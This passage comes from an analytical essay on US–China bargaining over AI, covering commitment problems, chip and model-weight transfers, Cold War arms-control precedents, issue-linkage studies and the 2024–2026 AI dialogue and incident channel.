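The result depends heavily on the cost of fighting. War between nuclear powers could cost far more than 0.15, and the follower would do better to accept 1.9 if the cost were above 2.1. The model is therefore a better guide to less destructive and more deniable actions, such as sabotage, which might do less to secure the follower's future share but could still set off a wider conflict.

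China Books Review expects China's incentives for sabotage to grow the further behind it believes it is. Brundage and Werner warn that if Beijing saw American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, it might speed up plans to invade Taiwan, target weak points in the chip supply chain or merge its AI industry into one national champion. In 2025, they did not think Beijing had reached that point. McGuire relies on fear of American reprisal to make China comply once the gap is wide, but he does not discuss what China might do while the gap is widening. In Fearon's model, that is the most dangerous period, because the follower can still act and expects to be weaker later.

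Some Chinese strategists already seem to fear a bargain with a stronger rival. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists think arms control concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. When Beall described how Washington and Moscow had built nuclear coordination, a Chinese counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". This reading of history may be wrong, but a government that believes it will want more than a promise about the future.

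The United States could help by slowing the shift. If the follower's share fell by 0.05 each period, from 0.4 to 0.1 over six periods, the leader could prevent a fight by offering 0.85 now, 0.75 next, and gradually less after that, because the follower would always get at least as much as it could by fighting. The leader could not do this if the shift came in a sudden jump. Qian mentions recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, as one way to widen the gap, and it is probably the most likely cause of a sudden jump.

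Another solution is to transfer something early that the leader cannot take back, or to limit the leader's growth. In the example, peace becomes possible if the follower can expect to claim at least 0.32 of each later period, since $1 + 9 \times 0.317 \approx 3.85$. The transfer has to protect the follower's future bargaining position. Offering to share benefits after winning the race, as Amodei and Aschenbrenner suggested, would not do that.

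When power is shifting quickly, delay is dangerous and separate small agreements do little. A warning line might prevent an accidental conflict, but it would not change the 0.1 that the follower expects later. Linkage can help if it ties the follower's restraint to early transfers or to limits on the leader that inspectors can check. Linking today's restraint to a reward in ten years would recreate the commitment problem.

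If the lead stays at about seven months, this problem is much milder, because China's share need not fall far. Uncertainty about that share is a bigger problem. Suppose China thinks its share will either stay at 0.4 or fall to 0.1, and must decide now whether to fight. Fighting is better than waiting if the chance of the fall is above about 28 percent. American talk of a two-year lead could therefore make a fight more likely even if the real lead is much smaller.

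China might also overtake the United States, which would reverse the problem. China Books Review calls for Beijing to promise restraint if its models ever move ahead, but China would then have the same reason to break its word as the leader in the example. American officials should give such a promise little weight unless it comes with inspection or other safeguards that would still work once China was ahead.

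### Chips and weights change the next bargain

Chips may be appealing as an early transfer because the United States cannot take them back, but they also increase China's power in later negotiations. Fearon examined this kind of good in a 1996 paper, *Bargaining over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. In his model, two states bargain over something like territory, and what each holds today affects how well it would do in a later war.

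Fearon found that states can bargain over goods that affect their future power without going to war. If they can divide the goods finely and power changes smoothly, they can keep adjusting the division peacefully, although the weaker state may have to concede a little more each time. Peace is harder to maintain when a small concession changes the balance of power abruptly. For example, a strategically important hill may be a tiny part of a country, but losing it could leave the rest much harder to defend.

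Suppose a batch of chips is worth 0.02 to China in ordinary business this year and also raises the share China can claim in each of nine later periods from 0.30 to 0.33. That increase is worth a total of 0.27 to China, more than thirteen times the commercial value, and the United States loses the same amount. A negotiator who looked only at this year's sales would greatly underestimate the stakes.

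This effect also makes an exchange harder. Linkage creates gains when two governments care about different things, but both care about their future bargaining power, and any power one gains, the other loses. Both can still gain from the chips' commercial value. Without that value, a sale would happen only if Beijing expected the chips to shift the balance of power more than Washington expected, which means at least one of them would be wrong.

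A rough calculation suggests that each doubling of America's advantage in computing power adds a little over three months to its lead in AI. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. On past trends, this should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation lets China recover about half of that. The calculation divides the 13 months equally among the four doublings that make up a 16-fold advantage.

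On that estimate, chips equal to only about 6 percent of the American laboratories' computing power would double what the Chinese laboratories have. That would cut a lead of six and a half months by about half, assuming that China kept learning as much as before from American models. The chips would matter even more if McGuire is right that China itself will produce only about 2 percent of the AI computing power of American firms in 2026.

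Model weights can change the balance even more abruptly than chips, because China could skip much of the work that produced a model by copying it. It would still need chips to run the copy and to develop a better model.

The United States could offer other benefits that would shift power less. China Books Review suggests using Mythos to look for flaws in the software of a negotiated list of important Chinese firms, in exchange for Chinese restraint. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests and limit the firms' use of the model, so China would get safer software without getting a copy of Mythos. Brundage and Werner similarly suggest that the US government pay to fix flaws in widely used open-source code. These repairs would be hard to undo, but they would probably improve China's future position too little to solve a severe commitment problem. They could also make Chinese systems harder for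 American intelligence agencies to enter.

Even a small sale of chips is therefore a poor choice for an easy first deal. If the United States wants to sell more chips, it should link the sale to something that offsets the shift in power, such as limits on training that are subject to inspection. If China refuses such limits, leaving the issue unsettled is safer than treating it as ordinary trade. Incident warnings hardly change future power, so the two countries can agree on them without first settling the question of chips.

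Each chip shipment matters more when the lead is short. If a shipment shortens the lead by three months, it removes half of a six-month lead but only an eighth of a two-year one. A government with a two-year lead could therefore risk selling more chips, although it would have less need for a deal.

How much chips matter is uncertain. The Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea thinks China's progress casts doubt on whether the United States can keep its lead, and credits Chinese researchers with getting more out of domestic hardware. If he is right, export controls matter less than Washington thinks, and the United States would give up less by trading chips for safety. ChinaTalk questions whether Chinese laboratories use computing power more efficiently, since American ones can run more experiments and copy Chinese innovations. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu delayed its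 releases because it had less access to advanced chips, which suggests chips still matter a great deal. Washington could test how much they matter by granting small, revocable amounts of rented computing power before selling chips it cannot recover.

### Harm that a follower can still do

A lead offers little protection from some of the risks that governments want to discuss. Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, but in one of ten attempts it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards did not prevent these attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company. But later models will be more capable, even if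 China remains six months behind.

The open release of many Chinese models makes this more urgent. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. UK AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the strongest closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. A longer American lead would give defenders more time to do this, but would not ensure that they did.

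Suppose that, in the earlier bargaining example, misuse and accidents will lower each side's payoff by 2 unless they cooperate. The disagreement points fall from 6 and 1 to 4 and −1, and the joint gain from an agreement rises from 3 to 7. The leader still ends up with 7.5 and the follower with 2.5, but each now gains 3.5 from agreeing instead of 1.5. A country that is far ahead then has a good reason to negotiate, provided it believes the danger is real.

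The two governments don't need a larger bargain to solve this problem. An agreement that removed only the shared danger would be worth 2 to each of them, whether their AI capabilities were level or two years apart. Even McGuire accepts that both countries have an interest in keeping dangerous models away from groups that might make biological weapons, and that cooperation will be necessary in the long run. This supports keeping such an agreement separate from any deal on chips.

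The size of the lead matters more when safety measures slow development. If a month of testing before release lowers China's payoff by 0.5 and the agreement adds 2, China should accept. If it is racing so hard that the month lowers its payoff by 2.5, it will refuse, even though the danger is the same. Restrictions on open release could also hurt China, because free models have helped its companies win users around the world. China may need a concession in return for accepting such measures, so they belong in a linked bargain.

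A short lead makes the leader reluctant too. David Sacks, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". ChinaTalk gives a reason to think that a delay would shrink the lead less than he feared. Chinese laboratories learn from released American models, so if American companies tested new models for an extra six months before release, Chinese laboratories would have to wait longer to learn from them. The true gap might stay about the same, although American companies could lose customers to Chinese competitors in the meantime.

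If that is right, the United States could require its own companies to test for longer without waiting for China to agree. It would still need China's cooperation to get warnings of accidents there and to have Chinese companies test their models. Both governments can see the value of an agreement on these two points without knowing the exact size of the lead, so uncertainty about its size is no reason to delay.

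## What earlier negotiations between rivals show

In 1963 the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, but the two governments still agreed to stop testing them in the atmosphere. They reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which were harder to verify.

### The test ban of 1963

American, British and Soviet negotiators began discussing a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. They got stuck on underground tests, because distant instruments could not reliably tell a small one from an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union seven times a year. Khrushchev offered three visits at most and suspected that the inspectors would be spies. Other countries could detect tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water without entering the Soviet Union. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited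 those tests and allowed underground ones to continue.

In a speech in East Berlin that July, Khrushchev also tried to link the ban to a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, refused to link the two, partly because West Germany feared that such a pact would amount to recognising East Germany. Khrushchev settled for a promise to discuss it later, and the pact never came about.

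Separation probably made a quick signature possible, but other pressures also pushed the two sides together. Besides the fear left by the Cuban missile crisis, voters were alarmed by radioactive fallout, and both governments had just finished large series of atmospheric tests, so stopping meant giving up less than it would have two years earlier. Kennedy hoped the treaty would hinder China's bomb programme, and Moscow was quarrelling openly with Beijing that month.

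It is harder to show that the 1963 partial test ban led to larger agreements. Its preamble promised to seek an end to all tests, but a comprehensive treaty opened for signature only in 1996 and has still not entered into force. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported the partial ban on condition that the United States kept up a vigorous programme of underground testing, and public pressure for a full ban faded once fallout declined.

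The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is more plausibly a successor, since its preamble refers back to the 1963 promise. But it mainly restricts countries without nuclear weapons, which suited both superpowers anyway. In 1974 the superpowers also agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons. A decade of research on telling explosions from earthquakes probably contributed more to that agreement than trust built in 1963 did.

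It is not clear that the partial ban prevented a full one. The two sides never agreed on what inspectors would be allowed to do, although the numbers of inspections they proposed, three and seven, look close enough for a compromise. A full ban might well have failed in the US Senate too.

### Reykjavik and the missile treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Moscow cleared the way for it that February by "untying the package" of medium-range missiles, strategic arms and missile defence, according to documents posted by the National Security Archive (2019).

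Gorbachev had insisted on that package at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. He offered deep cuts in strategic missiles and the removal of medium-range missiles from Europe if Reagan confined the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his programme for shooting down ballistic missiles, to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without a deal. He called the package a major step backward in his instructions after the summit, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. At Geneva the year before, he and Gorbachev had agreed to speed up work on an interim agreement on medium-range missiles alone.

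The view that linkage wrecked the talks in 1986 and separation rescued them in 1987 has much to support it, but Soviet records complicate it. Notes from the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, show that by 30 October 1986 Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's wording on SDI research. The National Security Archive thinks it was already too late. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, was about to throw the White House into crisis and cost Reagan his national security adviser. The American military also objected to abolishing ballistic missiles, because replacing them with conventional forces would be very expensive. With better timing, the package might have produced at least part of what the two leaders discussed.

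A chapter published by the Hoover Institution notes that a Politburo resolution had approved Gorbachev's negotiating points, and infers that he probably could not go beyond them at the summit. A practical disadvantage of packages is that a leader who changes one term may have to go back to everyone at home who agreed to the whole.

Public opinion was a major reason Gorbachev untied the package. In Politburo notes held by the National Security Archive, he complains that the Americans would use a deadlock to gain time for SDI, and says that untying the package and cutting 1,000 of the most powerful Soviet missiles would make the biggest impression on the outside world. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had recently returned from internal exile, was publicly urging the same separation, arguing that SDI would never work well enough to matter. Reagan, weakened by the Iran-Contra scandal, also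 needed a success.

Separating the issues required more concessions from Moscow than from Washington. The Soviet Union scrapped 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton describe how Gorbachev gave up some of the military's most advanced systems, above all the Oka, a new missile whose range Soviet officers put below the treaty's lower limit. He got no limit on SDI in return. Bargaining theory would predict roughly this result for a side that gives up its chance to trade one issue for another. But SDI never became the shield that Moscow had feared, so Gorbachev lost less than it seemed at the time.

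The link to SDI was also weaker for medium-range missiles than for the rest of the package. SDI was meant to stop long-range missiles aimed at the United States, so a country that cut those missiles while its rival built defences could no longer be sure of its deterrent. This made the link between SDI and long-range missiles substantive in Haas's sense. Missiles aimed at West Germany had little to do with SDI, and tying the two together was mostly a way to gain leverage.

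The later history fits this distinction. Moscow stopped insisting on a prior agreement about missile defence in 1989, and the two sides signed the START treaty on strategic arms in 1991. But the two issues remained connected. The Soviet Union declared that it might withdraw from START if the United States abandoned the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. When the United States did so in 2002, Russia announced the next day that it was no longer bound by START's successor, START II.

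### Kissinger's linkage

From 1969, President Nixon and Henry Kissinger made linkage the general method of American policy towards the Soviet Union. They wanted Moscow to help end the Vietnam War and to show restraint in the Third World. Moscow wanted grain, Western technology, limits on strategic arms and acceptance of its position in Europe. Kissinger hoped that a web of agreements would give Soviet leaders something to lose, and so a reason to behave moderately everywhere.

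West Germany was partly responsible for the clearest success of issue linkage. Chancellor Willy Brandt had signed a treaty with Moscow in 1970 that accepted Europe's post-war borders, but his government would not ratify it without a satisfactory agreement on access to West Berlin. The Soviets replied that they would not complete the Berlin agreement until West Germany ratified the treaty. Both took effect on the same day in June 1972. Each side had something the other badly wanted, the terms were specific, and neither had to deliver first.

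Nixon's summit in Moscow in May 1972 is more ambiguous evidence about linkage. It produced the first strategic arms agreements (SALT I and the treaty on missile defences), and Brezhnev went ahead with it two weeks after Nixon had mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Linkage may have made the summit too valuable for Brezhnev to cancel. But he also had another reason to go ahead, because Nixon had visited Beijing in February and the Soviet Union feared being on bad terms with both China and the United States.

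Linkage achieved much less on Vietnam itself. Kissinger had wanted to delay the arms talks until Moscow helped, but Congress and the NATO allies wanted them to start, so they began in November 1969 even though Moscow had given little help. Moscow went on supplying North Vietnam with weapons.

In the Third World, the policy failed more plainly. At the 1972 summit the two governments signed a set of Basic Principles, in which each promised not to seek unilateral advantage at the other's expense. The wording was so vague that both could claim to be complying. Washington shut the Soviets out of the peace process between Egypt and Israel, but objected when Soviet arms and Cuban troops arrived in Angola in 1975 and in Ethiopia two years later. A penalty can be linked to a breach only if the breach is reasonably clear, and the Principles did not define one. Local governments and movements had also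 invited the Soviets in, sometimes after Washington had refused to help them, so American policy gave the Soviets some of the opportunities that linkage was supposed to deny them.

President Carter's advisers disagreed about whether to link arms control to Soviet conduct elsewhere. Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, wanted to delay a second strategic arms treaty, SALT II, in response to Soviet intervention in the Horn of Africa. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the treaty was too important to American security to use as a penalty. Carter signed it in June 1979, then asked the Senate to set it aside to punish the Soviet Union for invading Afghanistan that December. Both governments still largely observed the treaty's limits until 1986, although it was not ratified. The United States did so because the limits served its own interests.

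Vance identified the main flaw in this use of linkage, which is that cancelling arms control would have hurt the United States too. The policy rested on a belief that Moscow wanted the treaties more than Washington did. Brzezinski answered that the United States applied linkage so inconsistently that Moscow never had to take it seriously. He may have been right about the inconsistency, but it is difficult to see how an administration could have avoided it when half of its own officials did not want to impose the penalty.

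### Trade and emigration

Trade was a better bargaining tool, because the Soviet Union needed it more than the United States did. In 1972 Nixon promised Moscow most-favoured-nation status, which meant the same low tariffs that other trading partners had. But Congress had to approve the tariffs, and it wanted its own concession in return. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik, who were concerned mainly about Soviet Jews, sponsored an amendment that denied the status to communist countries that restricted emigration.

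At first the threat of the amendment seemed to work. The Soviet Union had introduced a heavy exit tax on educated emigrants in August 1972 and stopped collecting it the following spring, while Congress was debating the amendment. Jewish emigration had already risen from about 400 people in 1968 to nearly 35,000 in 1973. Kissinger credited quiet diplomacy for the rise and tried to broker a compromise in which Moscow would give private assurances on emigration and Congress would grant lower tariffs. Jackson announced the terms in public, along with a target of 60,000 emigrants a year. Soviet leaders denied having agreed to them, and rejected the trade agreement soon after the amendment became law in January 1975.

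Emigration fell to about 13,000 that year. It recovered to some 51,000 in 1979, when Moscow hoped for SALT II and better trade terms, and dropped below 1,000 a year in the mid-1980s. Emigration tracked the general state of relations much more closely than it tracked the law, which did not change. The amendment does not deserve all the blame for the collapse of the trade deal, because Congress had also set a low limit on American export credits, which Moscow may have wanted more than lower tariffs.

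The demand caused trouble partly because it was humiliating. A government may trade away a quota of missiles, but this was a public concession to a foreign legislature on who may leave the country. The demand also came late, as a new condition on a trade deal. The Soviets had already settled their side of that deal in 1972, including a payment towards wartime debts.

Writing a link into law makes a government's demand more credible but makes it harder to promise the reward. Under the Jackson-Vanik amendment, which tied normal US trade relations to free emigration, Moscow could be sure that no president would quietly drop the demand, but much less sure that Congress would lift the restrictions once the demand was met. Russians could emigrate freely after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, but Congress did not repeal the amendment for Russia until 2012, and it added new sanctions over human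 rights in the same act.

### China's suspensions of 2022 and 2024

Recent relations between Washington and Beijing offer less support for separating issues. On 5 August 2022, two days after Nancy Pelosi left Taiwan, China cancelled three kinds of military contact: calls between theatre commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, narcotics, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants, though none of these issues had been part of a package that included Taiwan.

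The climate talks resumed after Xi and President Biden met in Bali that November. Military talks resumed in late 2023, as did cooperation on narcotics, and at the same time the United States lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police forensic institute. Narcotics cooperation had been separate from other disputes, but once Beijing suspended it, Beijing could offer to resume it in return for a concession.

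In July 2024 China's foreign ministry announced that it had suspended talks with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, the previous November. The arms sales may have been as much an excuse as a reason, since China had little to gain from the talks and so gave up little by stopping them. It has far fewer warheads than the United States, is building more, and has long held that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut theirs first.

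China's selection of targets suggests that it chose to link the issues in these episodes and could have kept them apart. Beijing cut the contacts that it thought mattered more to Washington than to itself, while keeping the arrangements that it needed. Three weeks after it suspended the climate talks, it signed an agreement that let American inspectors examine the audits of Chinese companies listed in New York. Without the agreement, American law would have forced those companies off the exchanges. In November 2024, with arms control talks still suspended, Xi joined Biden in affirming human control of nuclear weapons.

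The Cold War also provides an example of issue separation that lasted. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the American and Soviet navies promised to stop harassing each other's ships, and their officers met regularly to review complaints. The arrangement survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the worst tensions of the early 1980s. Both navies wanted to avoid collisions, and the meetings were too technical to be very useful as a political signal.

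The difference between "cannot" and "chose not to" may matter in practice, even though Washington could not stop Beijing from choosing. The choice seems to depend on what a government would lose by making it, and the drafters of an agreement can partly control that. An agreement that gives each side something useful every month is harder to give up over Taiwan than a dialogue that mainly leads to more meetings, though either government might still give it up in a bad enough crisis.

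### Alliances and farm trade

Statistical studies can at least include ordinary negotiations that rarely get books of their own. Poast searched diplomatic histories for failed attempts to form military alliances and combined them with a database of signed treaties. His data for 1815 to 1945 include 308 negotiations involving at least one European power, of which 181 ended in agreement and 127 did not.

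*Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, a dissertation, examines whether an offer of trade cooperation made an alliance more likely. States usually negotiate trade separately from alliances, so including it is a clear case of linkage. The dissertation matches each negotiation in which somebody made such an offer with a similar one in which nobody did, accounting for factors such as military strength, shared borders and whether a crisis was under way. It then compares how often the two groups reached agreement. For 1860 to 1945, it reports that trade offers raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points.

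That large effect rests on very few cases. Only 20 of the 308 negotiations included an economic offer, and only 12 of those concerned trade. Historians may also have failed to record offers made in talks that collapsed, which would make linkage look more effective than it was. When Poast allowed for missing offers, the largest effect consistent with his data and assumptions was 23 points.

He later ran the same kind of comparison for 1815 to 1859 and found that trade offers lowered the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points. He explains the contrast by saying that governments did not much value trade agreements until Britain and France signed the first major one in 1860, and he warns that the early sample is tiny. His explanation plausibly accounts for the offers not helping, but it doesn't obviously account for them doing so much harm. The 87-point difference between the two periods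 could also mean that a dozen offers are too few to measure the effect precisely.

Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, examined whether linked agreements hold by studying buffer states, which lie between two hostile rivals and have trouble finding reliable allies. Those whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than other buffer states, and their allies took advantage of them less. The trade may have given allies something to lose, or countries with a real interest in a neighbour's survival may be inclined both to trade with it and to defend it.

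Christina Davis studied linkage in three decades of American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade. Agreement in this area is difficult because farmers in both places are well organised and object to imports. *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis, 2004) concluded that tying agriculture to industrial goods encouraged Japan and the EU to open their markets, especially when an institution made the tie credible. A working paper, *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis, 2001), gives detailed estimates for the same period.

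Davis's study covers 156 negotiations with Japan and 114 with the EU between 1970 and 1999, most of them about a single product such as beef. She graded each outcome as no, minor or major liberalisation, and each negotiation from 0 to 3 by how firmly it tied farm goods to other sectors. Most negotiations graded 3 came from the Uruguay Round of 1986 to 1994, where governments had to accept or reject a single text covering everything. She used a statistical model to estimate how each feature of a negotiation changed the probability of major liberalisation, holding other factors such as budgets and economic growth constant.

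| Feature of the negotiation | Japan, change in percentage points | EU, change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Firm link to other sectors, compared with none | +70 | +41 |
| Ruling by a trade panel that the policy broke the rules | +66 | No clear effect |
| Formal legal consultations that settled before a ruling | No clear effect | +24 |
| Strong American threat of retaliation | +38 | No clear effect |

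Davis explains the effect through domestic politics. In a negotiation about beef alone, only farmers have a reason to lobby. If manufacturers will lose their own gains unless the government makes concessions on agriculture, they lobby too. When the head of the trade organisation put forward a single draft in December 1991, Japan's exporters' association endorsed all of it and urged the government to be more flexible on farming. Japan later gave way even on rice. In talks in 1998 that let each country go at its own pace, exporters stayed mostly silent and Japan refused even a small concession on fish.

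Linking issues loosely achieves much less. In the Tokyo Round of the 1970s, countries could choose which of ten agreements to join. Negotiators treated farming as a side issue, and Europe refused to change its agricultural policy, according to *Agricultural Trade*, Schoppa's review of Davis's book on the subject.

The Japanese results also give some support to separating issues. A panel ruling, usually on farm products alone, was almost as effective as a firm link. Japanese politicians could tell farmers that Japan had to follow international rules. However, the United States and China have no such panel for AI, and Europe ignored the rulings it disliked most.

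Davis's sample has fewer independent cases than its size suggests, because about 21 of the Japanese cases and 26 of the European ones come from the Uruguay Round, a single negotiation with one deadline. If something about that round other than linkage led governments to open their markets, its effect would be wrongly attributed to linkage in many cases. One aim of the round was to replace import quotas with tariffs, which the study also counts as major liberalisation.

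### When negotiators choose where to link

Both studies face a selection problem because negotiators choose when to link issues, presumably when they expect it to help. Comparing linked and unlinked talks therefore mixes the effect of linkage with the negotiators' judgement about when to use it.

A hypothetical example shows how linkage could appear to help even if it had no effect. Out of 100 negotiations, 50 are promising and have an 80 percent chance of success, and 50 are difficult and have a 20 percent chance. If negotiators link issues in 40 of the promising talks and 10 of the difficult ones, the linked talks succeed 34 times out of 50, or 68 percent of the time. The others succeed 16 times out of 50, or 32 percent. The difference is 36 points, the same as Poast's estimate, but here it arises only because negotiators linked issues more often in the promising talks.

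The error runs the other way if negotiators save linkage for talks that are already in trouble. The same figures then make linkage appear to lower the chance of agreement by 36 points. Poast's matching corrects for things he could measure, such as military strength, but not for what an ambassador knew from a private conversation. The problem is smaller in Davis's cases in one respect, because nobody decided product by product what to include in the Uruguay Round. But governments did choose to start a round that included farming, and the EU agreed only because it would also cover services.

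Histories of single negotiations have the same weakness. Brandt linked Berlin to his treaty because he saw that Moscow wanted the treaty. Gorbachev separated the issues in his package after concluding that Reagan would not give way and that a smaller deal was within reach. His success in 1987 is good evidence that separation suited the circumstances then, but weaker evidence of how it would have worked at another time.

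Neither study has cases where something unrelated to the prospects of agreement, such as two treaties happening to expire in the same year, decided whether issues were linked. We would want such cases to learn what linkage does in general. The samples also differ from the problem of rivals limiting a dangerous technology, since Poast's negotiators were trying to become allies and most of Davis's already were. The findings are a reason to take linkage seriously, but I would not put much weight on the size of the effects.

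### What carries over to AI

The dispute over Taiwan is the precedent that applies most directly to AI. It still divides the United States and China, and it led Beijing to suspend talks in 2022 and 2024. Taiwan is also more closely tied to AI than it was to climate change, because of its chip factories. A crisis there would affect the supply of computing power as well as relations between the two governments.

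The lesson of Jackson–Vanik applies to any bargain that needs Congress. If an American president offered chips in exchange for cooperation on AI safety, China would have to consider whether Congress might add a human rights demand after China had done its part. A deal that the president could carry out alone would avoid this risk, but the next president could undo it just as easily.

AI changes too fast for the Cold War timetable to be a good guide. Negotiators spent five years on the test ban and, with interruptions, six on the INF Treaty, but the weapons changed fairly slowly in that time. Governments also owned the missiles, so when Moscow scrapped the Oka, its generals were furious but no company lost a market. Private firms build the leading AI models and make money from them, so a limit on AI would meet the kind of domestic opposition that Davis found in farming. Her results suggest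 that negotiators could respond by including something that other industries want enough to lobby for.

The greatest difference from AI is that missiles could be counted. Under the INF Treaty, each side declared how many missiles it had and where they were, and inspectors watched their destruction. For thirteen years, inspectors also monitored the gates of a missile factory in each country. A missile is large, comes from a known plant and has one purpose, and a limit of zero means the same thing ten years later. This largely explains why Gorbachev and Reagan could reach a separate agreement on medium-range missiles while trusting each other so little on everything else.

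Chips are the part of AI that governments could most easily count, because they are physical objects made in a few factories. But the same chips can run a hospital's software one week and a forbidden training run the next, so counting them gives inspectors little information about how they are used. Inspectors also can't certify that a government has destroyed every copy of a trained model. And a fixed limit on computing power restricts developers less each year, as they learn to get the same results with less computation.

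The negotiators of 1963 handled a similar difficulty by banning only the kinds of test they could detect. Two governments could do the same with AI, perhaps by limiting training in very large data centres, which are hard to hide, and leaving research and small sites unrestricted. They should then expect developers to move to whatever the agreement leaves out, as the weapons laboratories did when they took their tests underground. Moving a test underground at least did not increase its explosive power. But a training run spread over many small sites, or one that needed less computing power because of better methods, could produce the kind of system the limit was supposed to prevent.

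## What the US–China talks on AI show

The United States and China have not yet tried to negotiate any limit on AI training. Between May 2024 and December 2026, they produced a short written statement about nuclear weapons, plans for a dialogue and an incident channel, and a spoken understanding about military decisions. They also fought repeatedly over chips and minerals during those years, so the record gives some evidence of how much a dispute on one issue affects cooperation on another.

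### From Geneva to the truces of 2025

At the Geneva talks in May 2024, the American delegation wanted to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese delegation wanted export controls lifted. The two sides issued no joint statement. The White House said afterwards it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. China was trying to bring chips into the negotiation, and the United States would not bargain over them. Beijing did not openly make further talks depend on chips, but no second round followed.

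In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks with this statement (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). The statement was separate from other disputes, since Beijing agreed to it despite having suspended arms control talks over Taiwan that July. About two weeks after the Lima meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls, and China answered with its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. Neither government withdrew the nuclear statement, but there was little to withdraw, since it had created no meetings to cancel or shipments to stop.

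The trade war of 2025 was different, because each side had something the other needed quickly. In April, as tariffs rose above 100 percent, China began requiring licences to export several rare earths and the magnets made from them. The United States in turn restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls on sales to China. The two governments agreed to a tariff truce in Geneva in May, then quarrelled over how slowly China was issuing licences. The United States stopped sales of chip-design software to put pressure on China. After talks in London in June, China sped up the licences and the United States lifted the software restrictions. In July the Trump administration said it would allow H20 sales again.

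American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether this was an exchange. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in June that the United States was not trading chips for rare earths. A month later he described the H20 as a negotiating chip, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that H20 sales were part of the deal over magnets. The same pattern returned in the autumn, when the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies and China announced much broader controls on rare earths. At the end of October, each side suspended its new measure for a year.

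This seems to be negotiation linkage, since the two governments exchanged restraint on minerals for restraint on technology. It also involved enforcement linkage, because both had retaliated across issues before reaching the deal. However, they were mostly trading away restrictions they had imposed a few months earlier. The exchange did not include AI safety or Nvidia's best chips. The truces show that the United States will bargain over some export controls if China can stop American factories from getting their magnets. An offer to test models for dangerous abilities would put far less pressure on Washington.

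### A dialogue inside the trade talks

Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent ranked it with trade and investment among the three most important results of the summit. He said its purpose was to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, while aisafetychina noted that the Chinese announcement gave no details of its scope. Bessent thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they started in September.

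The September session took place during the eighth round of US–China trade consultations. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), that round also covered tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of the 2025 truce. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, says that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, also led the AI dialogue.

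White House officials and diplomats conducted the 2024 talks in Geneva. Putting trade negotiators in charge of the later talks placed AI in the same forum as tariffs and soybeans. This made it easier to link issues, because the same two people knew what each side wanted on tariffs and on AI. But the issue most closely connected to AI is chip controls, and Greer, the US trade representative, said these were part of neither the AI talks nor the trade talks.

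During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two leaders agreed to hold further rounds of the AI dialogue and to set up the incident channel. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), describes an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next round in November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The published outcomes made neither the channel nor tariffs conditional on the other.

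The agreement left most of the work on the channel undone. The Straits Times quotes Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, who asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and which officials would be at each end. In mid-November the two governments were still trying to set up a working line, and it is unclear whether they have since done so. If a serious incident happened before the line was working, officials would have to rely on existing diplomatic and military contacts.

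The incident channel fits the advice to begin with an easy issue, but it is not clearly a case of starting small. Starting small also requires a plan to raise the stakes if both sides use the channel honestly, and neither government has announced one so far.

### The chip rule and the Shenzhen meeting

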